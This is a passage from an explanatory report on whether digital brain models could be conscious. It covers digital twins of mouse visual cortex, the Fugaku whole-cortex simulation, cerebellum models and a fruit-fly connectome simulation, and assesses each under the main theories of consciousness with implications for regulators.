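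In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) describe a successor with about 67,000 neurons. Their software calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the network's activity, which lets it adjust all the connections together until the activity matches recordings. In the April 2026 version, they report that training takes about 6.5 hours on a single graphics processor. They trained the network only on brief responses to moving stripes, but it also produced realistic responses to new contrasts and natural scenes.

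The successor therefore learns from recordings, as a twin does, but its neurons still affect one another. If this approach spreads, a regulator won't be able to tell from a model's training whether it is a twin or a circuit simulation.

### Background input in place of the rest of the brain

In a living mouse, V1 receives signals from many regions besides the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. Simulated neurons might fire too little without those other signals, so modellers add substitutes. Billeh's team used random background spikes to represent the rest of the brain. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes a similar solution in a model of a rat's touch cortex, where a noisy signal at each neuron's cell body makes up for the missing excitatory connections from outside the region.

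This noise is a crude substitute for the arousal drive. It doesn't depend on the model's visual input, but it might still prevent the simulated cortex from producing the slow waves found after hemispherotomy.

Dendritic integration theorists also care where on the neuron the noise arrives. Noise that enters at the cell body can make a layer 5 neuron fire without involving the tuft, where feedback normally arrives. Sending the same noise to the tuft instead would come closer to reproducing the mechanism they propose, even if the network's average activity looked no different.

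### What the MICrONS data add

Modellers of V1 once had to estimate most connections from the neurons' types and the distance between them. The MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) provides a map of actual connections. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents the data, which come from a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 excitatory neurons while the mouse watched films, then sliced the tissue and photographed it with electron microscopes. They reconstructed about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses in V1 and three neighbouring areas.

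Researchers can't record a mouse's responses to new stimuli after slicing its brain, so Wang's team built a digital twin of this mouse. Its median score ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, depending on the recording session. Researchers could then compare the twin's responses to new stimuli with the wiring of the real neurons. According to Bai, they found that neurons are more likely to connect with others that respond to the same kind of stimulus than with others that respond to the same part of the visual field.

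The twin's weights contain some information about anatomy, although its training included none. Software could use a neuron's 512 weights to identify which of four visual areas the neuron came from with 68% accuracy (chance is 25%), and which of 11 cell types it was with 32% accuracy (chance is 9%). But a model can predict a neuron's type or connections without containing them. The twin is still a set of separate readouts, even when it helps researchers discover how real neurons connect.

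The digital twin's account of what a neuron responds to isn't perfect either. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, the twin tended to place the part of the screen a neuron responds to closer to the centre than a traditional method did. This may be an artefact of the twin's design, or the traditional method may be less accurate.

The wiring data by themselves are a map with no activity, so there is no reason to think they could have experiences. But they matter for safety because programmers can use them to build more faithful circuits. Ito's team has already used wiring data from electron microscopy in its simulation.

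### What each model contains

The table compares Wang's twin with Billeh's simulation.

| Feature | Digital twin | V1 simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher visual areas | Predicts responses in five of them but does not simulate them as separate networks | Absent |
| Feedback | Recurrent units in the core, but no signals between areas | None from higher areas; many connections within V1 |
| Higher-order thalamus | Absent | Absent; the thalamic module imitates only the visual relay |
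| Midbrain | Absent | Absent |
| Arousal drive | Recorded running speed and pupil size adjust the responses | Random background input helps to keep neurons active |
| Layer 5 dendrites | Absent, although the twin predicts responses of some layer 5 neurons | Branches in the detailed version only |

A simulated branching dendrite produces calcium spikes only if its equations include the necessary ion channels. Modellers can save a great deal of computation by letting the branches conduct signals passively, but such branches would lack the mechanism in dendritic integration theory. Someone assessing a detailed simulation would therefore have to check the equations as well as the shape of the neurons.

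### Does the right output require the right mechanism?

In Lamme's experiments on monkeys, V1's response to a textured square grew after a short delay, which Lamme attributes to feedback from higher areas. A twin trained on fast enough recordings could learn to reproduce this delayed increase without any higher area to send feedback. Its output would then look like evidence of recurrent processing even though none had occurred.

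Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) recognise this gap in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, describing digital twins as "not circuit-level mechanistic models of cortex". They trained eight kinds of twin on the same recordings from three freely moving mice, changing only the part of the network that first processes the images. Two of the twins predicted the neurons' responses about equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But the researchers could identify the angle of a striped pattern from one twin's internal features 78% of the time, and from the other's 61% of the time. Guessing among the eight angles would be right 12.5% of the time.

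Across the eight kinds, twins that predicted responses better also tended to contain more usable information about angle and contrast. Their activity was also spread over more dimensions, which is closer to what researchers have found in mouse V1. Training a twin to predict neurons may therefore lead it to represent images in some of the ways the cortex does. This falls far short of reproducing the connections between neurons, and two twins with the same score can still differ internally.

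Even a simulation made of neurons can produce the right activity through the wrong mechanism. Ito's team removed biological constraints on synapse strengths and found that the network's activity could persist while its wiring patterns became unrealistic. A good match with recordings is therefore weak evidence that any model has the mechanism a theory of consciousness requires.

Correct output is not enough for experience under any of the main accounts. A huge table of recorded responses would also give the right output for every film in it, but these accounts give no reason to call the table conscious. A twin that reproduces only the cortex's output is therefore safe under all of these accounts.

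A twin might carry out the relevant processing in its own way. Birch classes the global workspace and recurrent processing theories as "computational functionalist", meaning that they tie experience to a kind of computation rather than a kind of tissue. On these theories, the twin's lack of realistic neurons doesn't rule out consciousness, and one has to check what its core computes. Theorists who attribute consciousness to special properties of layer 5 cells can rule it out much more quickly, since the twin contains no such cells.

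### The verdict under each account

Lamme, Dehaene, Merker and the other theorists developed their theories to explain brains. The verdicts here are inferences from what each theory requires, and the theorists might judge these models differently.

The hot zone account gives the least reason to rule out consciousness in the V1 simulation. V1 lies in the occipital lobe, and the simulated neurons have dense connections in both directions, the feature of posterior cortex that Tononi emphasises. Defenders of the hot zone can argue, as Crick and Koch did, that V1 probably only sends input to the areas that produce visual experience. In that case the model is probably not conscious, but the account can't rule it out because it doesn't specify a minimum amount of cortex needed for consciousness. Tononi would also say that the model is not conscious, because his theory applies to the computer's hardware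 rather than to the simulated neurons.

Consciousness is easier to rule out in the twin on the hot zone account. Calling the twin a model of six areas makes it sound more worrying than it is. It predicts activity in several posterior areas, but the predicted neurons don't interact, so it lacks the connections that are supposed to make those areas important for consciousness.

Recurrent processing theory makes experience in the V1 simulation unlikely, since no higher area sends feedback, but the sideways connections within V1 leave some doubt. The theory also makes the twin's core worth examining, because its units exchange signals from one frame to the next. These exchanges all take place in the last stage of processing and never change how the earlier stage analyses the image, whereas in Lamme's account the lower areas adjust their responses when feedback arrives. The twin probably does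 not meet his condition, although someone who counted any recurrence in a visual network could disagree, and that standard would also include many ordinary video-processing programs.

Under global workspace theory, we can be confident that neither model is conscious. The V1 simulation has no memory, planning or decision systems to receive a broadcast. The twin has no broadcast in the theory's sense. Its core makes its features available to tens of thousands of readouts at once, but each readout only converts them into a number and sends nothing back to the core.

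The thalamocortical account also rules out consciousness in both models. The twin has no thalamus, and the V1 simulation has only a one-way imitation of a relay. This conclusion is slightly less certain under dendritic integration theory, where the thalamus may be needed only to let the tuft affect the cell body. If the detailed simulation had dendrites that could produce calcium spikes, and signals from neighbouring neurons or background noise reached the tufts, parts of the mechanism might operate without a thalamus. The simulation would still lack feedback from higher areas and the loops that the full theory describes. The point-neuron version doesn't raise this problem because it has no dendrites.

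On the midbrain account, neither model has what experience requires, because neither chooses between targets, actions and needs, and neither has circuits for emotion. The twin's running speed input was recorded from a mouse, so the twin doesn't choose whether to run. Neither model meets Birch's brainstem rule, since random noise and recorded pupil sizes don't regulate arousal.

Wang's twin therefore passes on every main account with fairly high confidence, if an inspection of the core supports the reading given here. The V1 simulation doesn't quite pass, because the hot zone and recurrent processing accounts make experience unlikely but don't rule it out. Doubt remains mainly because these theories leave some things unspecified, such as how much cortex or recurrence would be enough for experience. There is no positive evidence that this simulation experiences anything.

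### Adding one feature at a time

Suppose a team extends the V1 simulation to study how a mouse recognises objects. The table shows where, under each theory, we could no longer be confident that the model isn't conscious, assuming background input already keeps its activity in a waking pattern.

| Model | What changes |
|---|---|
| V1 with visual input | Hot zone and recurrent processing accounts already leave some doubt |
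| Add higher visual areas, with forward connections only | The hot zone account no longer gives a negative answer |
| Add feedback between the areas | Recurrent processing theory no longer gives one either |
| Add a two-way loop with the higher-order thalamus | The thalamocortical account no longer gives one |
| Add an arousal drive, if there was none before | Negative answers that relied on a sleep-like state disappear |

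Adding higher visual areas to a model of V1 matters on the hot zone account because activity in those areas follows what an animal sees. If signals between areas went only forward, the connections between them wouldn't contribute to consciousness under integrated information theory. But each area would still contain its own two-way connections, and the missing feedback wouldn't reassure someone who accepted the hot zone on anatomical grounds alone.

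Feedback then lets areas exchange signals, as Lamme's theory requires for consciousness. It might also send signals to the tufts of layer 5 neurons, if the model has them. Using point neurons, which have no tufts, would avoid that second problem, but the areas would still exchange signals.

Modellers took both of these steps in the macaque more than a decade ago. *Full-density multi-scale account of structure and dynamics of macaque visual cortex* (2015) describes a simulation of all the vision-related areas of the cortex, with detailed connections within and between them. Its neurons fired irregularly and out of sync, unlike neurons during the slow waves of deep sleep. Activity also spread from higher areas to lower ones, which the researchers compare to experiments on visual imagery. People can have vivid experiences when they imagine a scene, so this kind of activity should concern anyone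 who takes Lamme's theory seriously. The resemblance doesn't show that the simulation imagined anything, since activity could flow in a similar direction without the other processes involved in human imagination.

How much a thalamic loop matters depends on which nuclei it includes. If the simulated visual relay received signals from V1, the model would contain a loop, but not through the nuclei that most concern thalamocortical theorists. Adding the lateral posterior nucleus, the mouse's counterpart of the pulvinar, would matter much more because it exchanges signals with many visual areas. A theorist such as Bogen would still require the intralaminar nuclei before accepting that the model might be conscious. But a cautious regulator should stop relying on thalamocortical theory to rule out consciousness once any higher-order nucleus joins the loop, since the broader thalamocortical account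 doesn't specify which ones are enough.

The arousal drive comes last in the table, but most modellers add it first. If they left it out until the end, and the cortex stayed silent or in slow waves, the hot zone, recurrent processing and thalamocortical accounts might all still imply with fair confidence that the model was not conscious during the earlier steps. Adding the drive could then remove the grounds for all three conclusions at once. But leaving out the drive does not guarantee that the cortex stays silent or in slow waves, because a programmer might set the neurons' thresholds so low that visual input alone kept them active. The regulator would need to check the activity itself, including when the model received no visual input.

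Workspace theorists could still answer no after all of these additions, as long as they think a broadcast needs systems outside the visual areas. Their answer would become less secure if the added areas began to hold information and use it for several tasks. The midbrain account would also still exclude the model if the drive were only noise, but not if the team replaced the noise with a simulated upper brainstem that weighed needs and selected actions, such as looking towards food when the model was short of energy.

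The same additions would have less effect on a digital twin. A twin that also predicted the activity of neurons in the thalamus and midbrain would have more outputs, but those outputs still wouldn't affect one another. Bai reports that Wang's team plans to extend its method to other brain areas and to primates, and that the senior researcher, Andreas Tolias, expects twins of at least parts of the human brain. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* already describes a twin of activity in a midbrain structure, but that model predicts signals in the nerve endings that arrive from the eye, not in the midbrain's own neurons.

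A twin would need a new assessment if its builders connected its outputs back to its inputs. For example, they might let predicted midbrain activity set the pupil size and running speed that enter the modulation module. The twin's predictions would then influence its own later activity, so an assessor could no longer treat the predicted neurons as passive readouts.

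## A simulation of the whole mouse cortex

In November 2025, the Allen Institute and several Japanese partners announced that they had simulated a mouse's entire cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The simulation contains V1, the higher visual areas, the rest of the posterior cortex and the frontal cortex, but no midbrain. Cortical theorists therefore have more reason to worry about it than about a model of V1, but midbrain theorists do not.

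### What the team built

According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* (2025), the model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The title of the research paper, by Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues, gives the number of neurons as nine million, about 40 times as many as in Billeh's model of V1.

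Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire (2025) that each simulated neuron is a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), which led the Japanese part, adds that the neurons have 15 types of ion channel and that the calcium concentration inside them changes as current spreads.

The location of those channels would matter to dendritic integration theorists. Neulite, the program that simulates the neurons, uses what the Allen Institute calls perisomatic models. According to the Allen Institute's *Computational Modeling*, researchers adjust these models to reproduce the firing patterns of individual cells. "Perisomatic" means "around the cell body", and models of this type normally have active channels only there. Their branches conduct signals passively, so the simulated neurons lack the calcium spikes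 that dendritic integration theorists consider important.

The full Fugaku supercomputer took at most 32 seconds to calculate each second of cortical activity. Arkhipov says such detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time. The announcement doesn't say how many seconds the team simulated.

The announcement describes the cortex as in a "resting state" but doesn't explain what kept the neurons active. In brain research, the phrase usually refers to someone who is awake with nothing to do. Here it may mean only that the model had no stimulus to process, so the phrase doesn't establish that the simulated activity was a waking pattern rather than slow waves. The announcement also doesn't mention a thalamus, and Arkhipov distinguishes this model from one of the whole mouse brain, which would need about 70 million neurons.

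He also says that the cortical model has no plasticity, so its connections don't change with experience. It has no neuromodulators, the chemicals that the brain's arousal systems use to adjust the cortex, and its sensory input isn't very detailed. Arkhipov warns that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

The wiring is also partly guesswork. Schons notes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the largest piece of rodent brain imaged in enough detail to trace its connections is only about a cubic millimetre. Anyone who models a larger region has to make assumptions about which neurons connect.

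### Why this is a hard case for a rule about omissions

A regulator might allow any model without a brainstem, because cortical and midbrain theorists agree that people without a working brainstem have no experiences. This rule would allow the Fugaku simulation, and also a perfect copy of the cortex kept awake by background input. A rule against models of the posterior cortex would prohibit the simulation even if the midbrain account were true and the simulation had no experiences.

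The table shows what each account implies about the simulation as built and about a more faithful successor that still contained only cortex, assuming for now that a digital simulation can have experiences.

| Account | As built | A more faithful cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior hot zone | All the regions are present, so doubt rests on the crude wiring and activity | Could suffice |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback between visual areas may not affect their responses as it does in a brain | Could suffice once it does |
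| Global workspace | Frontal and parietal areas are present, but nobody has shown that they broadcast information | Could suffice if they do |
| Thalamus and cortex together | Insufficient | Insufficient unless added code does the work of the higher-order thalamus |
| Dendritic integration | Insufficient, because the branches are passive | Uncertain once calcium spikes can affect the cell body |
| Midbrain | Insufficient | Insufficient |

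Birch's position R1 holds that sentience requires mechanisms that only primates have. If so, a mouse isn't sentient, and a copy of its cortex wouldn't be either. This gives little reassurance to a regulator who takes the other four positions seriously.

Leaving out the features that Arkhipov lists is a weaker safeguard against experience than it seems. People dream with hardly any sensory input, and people who can't form new memories are still conscious, so the lack of detailed input and plasticity doesn't rule out experience. The lack of neuromodulators matters more because they help keep the cortex in a waking pattern, but as with V1 models, other background input might partly replace them.

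The simulation as built is probably not conscious even on the cortical accounts, because its wiring is approximate and nobody has shown that its areas process information together as a mouse's do. These faults are only a temporary safeguard, because neuroscientists want to correct them to learn more about epilepsy or Alzheimer's disease. Leaving out the midbrain, by contrast, remains a safeguard as the rest of the model becomes more accurate.

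Schons says a faithful emulation needs, among other things, verified wiring, cells that aren't neurons, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. Verified wiring would make it harder for hot zone and recurrent processing theorists to rule out experience. Interacting neuromodulators would restore part of the arousal system. A virtual body would concern midbrain theorists if the modellers also added an upper brainstem that used the body to satisfy needs, but not on its own. Arkhipov's long-term goal is to simulate the entire brain, and a faithful model of the entire brain would include everything these accounts require.

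The number of neurons in a simulation doesn't show how close researchers are to that goal. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the scale of a human brain, run on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation's structure is based on magnetic resonance imaging, which can't show individual neurons, so the program has to fill in the connections between them. A rule about missing regions is of little use here, because the model covers the whole brain. The reason to doubt that it is conscious is that it reproduces so little of the brain's detailed organisation.

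### Can a simulation have experiences at all?

Perhaps a simulated cortex doesn't experience anything, however accurate it is, just as a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet. If so, regulators could stop worrying about which brain regions digital models contain.

Two main groups defend that conclusion. Biological theorists think consciousness requires something alive. Integrated information theorists think it depends on the machine's physical structure, which *Consciousness and AI* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as neither a computational property nor a distinctively biological one. Functionalists disagree with both groups. They think a system is conscious because of how its states affect one another, so a computer that reproduced the right organisation would be conscious too.

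### Integrated information theory and the physical computer

Tononi and Koch argue that even a flawless simulation of every neuron and synapse in a human brain would experience nothing. Phi measures how the physical parts of a system affect one another, so Tononi and Koch would calculate it for the computer's circuits, not for the neurons the program describes.

The two switches from the earlier discussion of phi show the difference. Each switch took the other's last position, and the pair had 2 bits of integrated information. Suppose a computer simulates them by storing the positions of A and B in two memory cells. The processor copies A's value to a temporary cell, then B's value to A's cell, then the temporary value to B's cell. The stored values change just as the switches' positions would. But the two cells never act on each other directly, and on most ticks of the computer's clock,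 each keeps its own value. On those ticks, the pair of cells, considered apart from the rest of the computer, is like the switches that copied their own last positions, which had no integrated information.

This example leaves out the processor, the clock and the memory that holds the program, which a full analysis would include. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Koch and Tononi, considered those parts too in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). They compared a simple network of on/off units with a basic computer that reproduced everything the network did. Applying the theory, they concluded that the two would not have the same experience, whatever the simulated network was for.

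Someone might object that the cells do swap values if each tick is long enough for the processor to finish the whole exchange. Defenders of the theory can reply that describing the machine this way doesn't change its causal structure, because the cells still depend on a shared processor and clock and so aren't separate parts that act directly on each other.

Fugaku has far more parts than the computer that Findlay and colleagues analysed. Feng and colleagues report that the mouse simulation used 145,728 of its nodes, or about one node for every 62 neurons. Each node has 48 processor cores, so there was little more than one neuron per core. Even so, the physical connections between the cores don't match the connections between the neurons. Signals travel through shared memory and a general-purpose network, which stay the same when Fugaku forecasts the weather.

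To save memory, Feng and colleagues' human-scale simulation can recalculate a synapse's properties when it needs them instead of storing them, so a synapse may have no lasting physical counterpart. A functionalist may not mind, as long as each spike still has the right effect. For an integrated information theorist, this is another reason not to treat the simulated network as a physical one.

Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticises this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with neurons simulated on an ordinary computer. Each simulated neuron sends the same signals as the original, so the person would go on describing a sunset just as before. If integrated information theory is right, the experience would disappear at some point while the person continued to say that nothing had changed.

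Defenders can accept this result, since they don't think speech proves experience. But they would also have to accept that a person's own judgements about whether they are conscious could stay exactly the same while their experience disappeared. That is hard to believe, though it isn't a contradiction. Findlay and colleagues' conclusion is also only as secure as the theory they derive it from.

### Seth's biological view

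Anil Seth, who helped raise the question of whether a disconnected hemisphere could be an island of awareness, defends a version of biological naturalism. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, forthcoming in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, he questions whether computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

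Seth thinks that brains can't be separated into software and hardware as cleanly as computers usually can. A neuron takes in energy, repairs itself and maintains its membrane, and these processes influence how it fires. He also thinks that the most basic experiences come from the brain's regulation of the living body, whose temperature and blood chemistry have to stay within narrow limits.

On this view, a virtual body wouldn't solve the problem. The Fugaku simulation uses numbers to represent calcium but contains no calcium. A later version might similarly store a number for blood sugar without needing any sugar. If that number fell to zero, the program could mark the mouse as starved, but the computer would be unharmed.

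Biological naturalists point out that every system we confidently consider conscious is alive. This is a reason for caution about machines, but it doesn't show that life is necessary for consciousness. The same systems also have carbon-based cells and an evolutionary history, and we don't usually assume that each of these is essential. A kidney organoid is alive, so if it isn't conscious, life isn't sufficient either. Biological theorists therefore need to explain which living processes matter and why an artificial process couldn't play the same role.

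Seth thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely if AI continues to develop as it has so far, but that it becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. A detailed brain simulation is more brain-like than most AI in its organisation, but not in its material. His view is therefore a reason to worry less about the Fugaku simulation, but it doesn't show that every later brain model would be safe.

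### The functionalist reply

Whether the comparison with a storm works depends on what experience is. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, because wetness requires actual water. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really adds numbers. If experience is more like adding than like being wet, a simulation could have it.

Kanai and Ma develop this reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026). They accept that a computer isn't conscious just because someone can interpret its states as those of a brain. With enough freedom of interpretation, one could describe almost any physical object as carrying out almost any computation. Their *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) gives the example of a changing voltage that one observer reads as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and another as share prices, though the voltage itself doesn't make either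 reading correct.

Ma and Kanai reply that a computation also consists of causes and effects that don't depend on interpretation. Engineers choose to call a high voltage in a transistor "1", but whether that voltage switches the next transistor doesn't depend on what they call it. Ma and Kanai therefore propose two requirements for any computational property that might matter to consciousness. The property must be present however observers label the system's states, and the system's parts must influence one another in ways that would show up if someone interfered with them.

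The Allen Institute's animation of the mouse cortex doesn't meet the second requirement. It shows neurons flashing as they fire, but removing one flash wouldn't change the later ones. In the simulation itself, preventing a neuron from firing could change the activity of the neurons it connects to, and then of others. The simulation therefore reproduces some of what would happen if the sequence of firing changed.

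Kanai and Ma previously identified a system's states by how the whole system would respond to every possible series of inputs. That made a huge lookup table equivalent to a network that gave the same responses. They now think this was incomplete, because consciousness may depend on how a system produces its responses. Their newer definition also covers how interfering with each internal part would affect the others. The newer definition supports distinguishing a digital twin, whose predicted neurons don't affect one another, from a circuit simulation.

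They conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, any system with the same relevant organisation has the same conscious properties, whether or not it is called a simulation. They don't claim that present digital systems have that organisation. They also argue that anyone who says a simulation can't be conscious has to identify what it lacks.

Findlay and colleagues point to direct causal relations between physical parts, and Seth points to life. Kanai and Ma's argument therefore defeats the quick comparison with wet computers but doesn't show either of these more detailed views is false.

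Functionalists and integrated information theorists disagree largely about whether indirect influence between simulated neurons is enough for consciousness. Functionalists can think of the neurons as influencing each other through the processor, just as two people who exchange letters influence each other even though every letter passes through a sorting office. Integrated information theorists would include the processor in the system they assess, and its structure stays much the same whatever it simulates. No obvious experiment could decide between them, because a simulation would behave identically whichever side was right.

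Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat such disputes as disagreements about which level of description matters. They distinguish a system's behaviour, its computations, its intrinsic causal structure, its organisation as an organism, and its relation to its environment. Seth and Shanahan both co-wrote the paper, which shows that people can accept this description of the disagreement without agreeing on the answer. The mouse simulation has no body to behave with, and the strongest case that it is conscious rests on its computations. A functionalist could consider those enough, while Seth would look for the properties of an organism.

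Chandaria and colleagues also show how much the choice of level can matter. In their illustrative assessments of large language models, the probability of a capacity for consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they interpreted the evidence and how much credence they gave each level. They warn that these figures aren't empirical estimates. They haven't assessed the mouse simulation, but the result would probably depend heavily on the same choices if they did.

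### What the dispute means for content limits

Each view would lead a regulator to examine something different.

| View | Does it matter which brain regions a digital model contains? | What should the regulator examine? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Yes | The model's organisation and activity |
| Integrated information theory | No, on an ordinary computer | The physical structure of the machine |
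| Seth's biological naturalism | Probably not, on present computers | Living tissue and machines that become more life-like |

A regulator who was certain of either of the last two views could allow even a faithful simulation of a whole human brain on an ordinary computer, but few people should be that certain. Global workspace theory and recurrent processing theory both tie experience to a kind of computation, so a regulator who takes either seriously can't dismiss functionalism.

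Partial doubt about functionalism lowers the estimated risk of digital simulations but doesn't show which ones are safer. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a digital simulation could be conscious at all. If it could, they would give a model of the whole cortex a 10% chance of being conscious and a model of V1 a 1% chance. The overall chances are then 3% and 0.3%, so the larger model is still ten times as likely to be conscious. Limits on what a model may contain therefore remain useful, unless the chance that any digital simulation could be conscious is so low that even the larger model's risk is acceptable.

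Regulators should also hold reassuring theories to the same standard as worrying ones. Birch leaves out the strong version of integrated information theory because he thinks it lacks evidence. Someone who does the same can't then use the theory to show that a simulation of the cortex is harmless.

### Brain-like hardware

Engineers also build neuromorphic chips, whose design borrows from the brain. These chips typically place memory close to the circuits that use it and send signals when simulated neurons fire. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes using 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips to run a network based on the wiring of a whole fruit fly brain.

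Functionalists hold that moving a brain model from Fugaku to a neuromorphic chip wouldn't affect whether it is conscious if the relevant organisation stayed the same, but integrated information theory implies that it could. A machine with a separate physical part for each neuron and direct connections in both directions might have a high phi, even if an ordinary computer running the same model did not. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* explains that the theory's defenders think some current AI systems are already slightly conscious and that engineers could design systems with as much consciousness as they liked.

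A neuromorphic chip isn't necessarily such a machine. Each core of a Loihi 2 chip handles many simulated neurons in turn, so the neurons share circuits. An integrated information theorist would have to analyse the chip itself, and might conclude that it was closer to an ordinary processor than to a brain. Conversely, a machine with the right physical connections could have a high phi without simulating any part of a brain, so limits on which brain regions a model contains wouldn't apply to it.

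Seth thinks that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like, which also gives some reason for extra care. A neuromorphic chip still isn't alive, so he wouldn't have to consider it conscious. But moving an approved cortical model from a supercomputer to such a chip would weaken one of the reasons for thinking the model was safe. Permission to run the model should therefore specify the type of machine as well as the brain regions.

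## Models of the cerebellum and of the fruit fly brain

A simulation can be very large and still give little reason to worry that it has experiences. The human cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, yet a full-scale model of it is probably safe under every main account of consciousness. A fruit fly's whole brain has fewer neurons than the simulation of mouse V1 described earlier, but it controls an animal that some theorists believe can feel.

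### Why the cerebellum arouses little suspicion

The cerebellum has about 80% of the neurons in a human brain but only 10% of its mass, as Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki note in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (2020). The cortex has 82% of the mass and 19% of the neurons.

Birch describes people born without a cerebellum, and their cases show that experience doesn't require one. A modeller, though, needs to know whether a cerebellum alone would have experiences, and these cases don't rule that out. If a cerebellum had experiences separate from the ones a person can describe, someone born without one would have no way of noticing that those experiences were missing.

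The cerebellum's wiring gives a better reason for confidence. Signals from the pons reach small, very numerous neurons called granule cells, which excite the much larger Purkinje cells. The Purkinje cells inhibit the neurons that carry the result out of the cerebellum. Each small patch works largely by itself, and signals mostly travel one way, so Tononi and his colleagues expect the cerebellum's phi to be low. Workspace theorists would find no broadcast in it, and Lamme would find no higher areas sending signals back to lower ones.

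The cerebellum isn't entirely one-way, because granule cells also excite Golgi cells, which inhibit them in return, but these loops are local. A more serious challenge is that Michikawa and colleagues imaged the entire surface of the cerebellum and found that all its modules were always active together. According to *Real-Time Simulation of a Cerebellar Scaffold Model on Graphics Processing Units*, this suggests that the modules work as a whole. It doesn't follow that they affect one another, since shared input could also activate them together. Michikawa's result weakens the claim that the modules do separate jobs more than the claim that they hardly interact.

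### Has the field dismissed the cerebellum too quickly?

Coppola complains that researchers have discounted the cerebellum, despite the evidence his review presents from brain scans and stimulation. In an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he concludes that the cerebellum, like the newer parts of the brain, seems to "expand and refine" consciousness.

This is a fair criticism of the research, but it gives a modeller little reason to worry. The cerebellum could refine an experience by changing the signals it sends to the rest of the brain, but a model of the cerebellum alone has nowhere to send them. Coppola himself attributes basic consciousness to the oldest parts of the brain.

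He could make a stronger argument from the children with hydranencephaly. They usually keep their cerebellum as well as their brainstem, so if they are conscious, the cerebellum might be contributing. To rule that out, researchers would need to study children or animals that lacked both the cortex and the cerebellum. But even if the cerebellum does contribute alongside a working brainstem, that wouldn't show that it is enough for consciousness without one.

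### A human-scale cerebellum

Yamaura and colleagues simulated 68 billion neurons on the K computer, then Japan's leading supercomputer. They divided the cerebellum into one-square-millimetre tiles of about 830,000 neurons each, some 99% of them granule cells. Only neighbouring tiles exchanged spikes. This division works only for a brain region in which most connections are short. That feature makes the cerebellum easy to spread across a supercomputer, and theorists doubt that the cerebellum is conscious for much the same reason.

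The team tested the model on a reflex that makes the eyes follow a drifting scene. They fed it a signal that rose and fell with the scene's speed, and the Purkinje cells' firing rates varied within the range recorded in animals. The model had no plasticity, so it couldn't learn to improve the reflex. Simulating one second took almost ten minutes.

The model also contained simplified cells from the pons and the inferior olive, which are parts of the brainstem. A rule against simulating any of the brainstem would prohibit this model, even though these cells only supplied input and did not regulate arousal or choose actions.

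*Real-Time Simulation of a Cerebellar Scaffold Model on Graphics Processing Units* describes a smaller model from 2021 that runs as fast as a real cerebellum. Its developers say they could enlarge it by adding processors, and they suggest using it to study how modules share a task. If they added strong two-way connections between the modules, the argument from wiring would weaken, but the model would still lack a cortex, a thalamus and a midbrain.

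### A simulation of the whole fly brain

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly. The wiring came from a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and connections that researchers traced in electron microscope images. Software predicted which chemical messenger each neuron uses, and so whether it excites or inhibits others.

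Every neuron in the model follows the same equation:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / 20 ms

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is its recent input, which fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. A spike arriving through one synapse changes g by 0.275 millivolts. Because g fades before v can fully respond, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to deliver a spike at the same instant to make a resting neuron fire.

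The model leaves out the neurons' shapes, direct electrical connections between them, slower chemical signals and internal states such as hunger. None of its neurons fire until an experimenter activates some of them.

When Shiu's team activated the model's sugar-detecting neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and ten did. Four of the other 95 also did.

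Across all the experiments, 91% of 164 predictions were correct. That figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because most of the 106 types tested in one experiment had no effect, and guessing "no effect" every time would have been correct for 87% of them. Without that experiment, the overall figure is 84%, which is still impressive for such simple neurons. But even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, so these tests are better evidence about particular reflexes than about whether the model as a whole works like a fly's brain.

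### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems gave Shiu's model a virtual body. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the embodied model in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). That number matches the accuracy figure for Shiu's model without a body, and the company's technical account does not describe an accuracy test of the embodied model.

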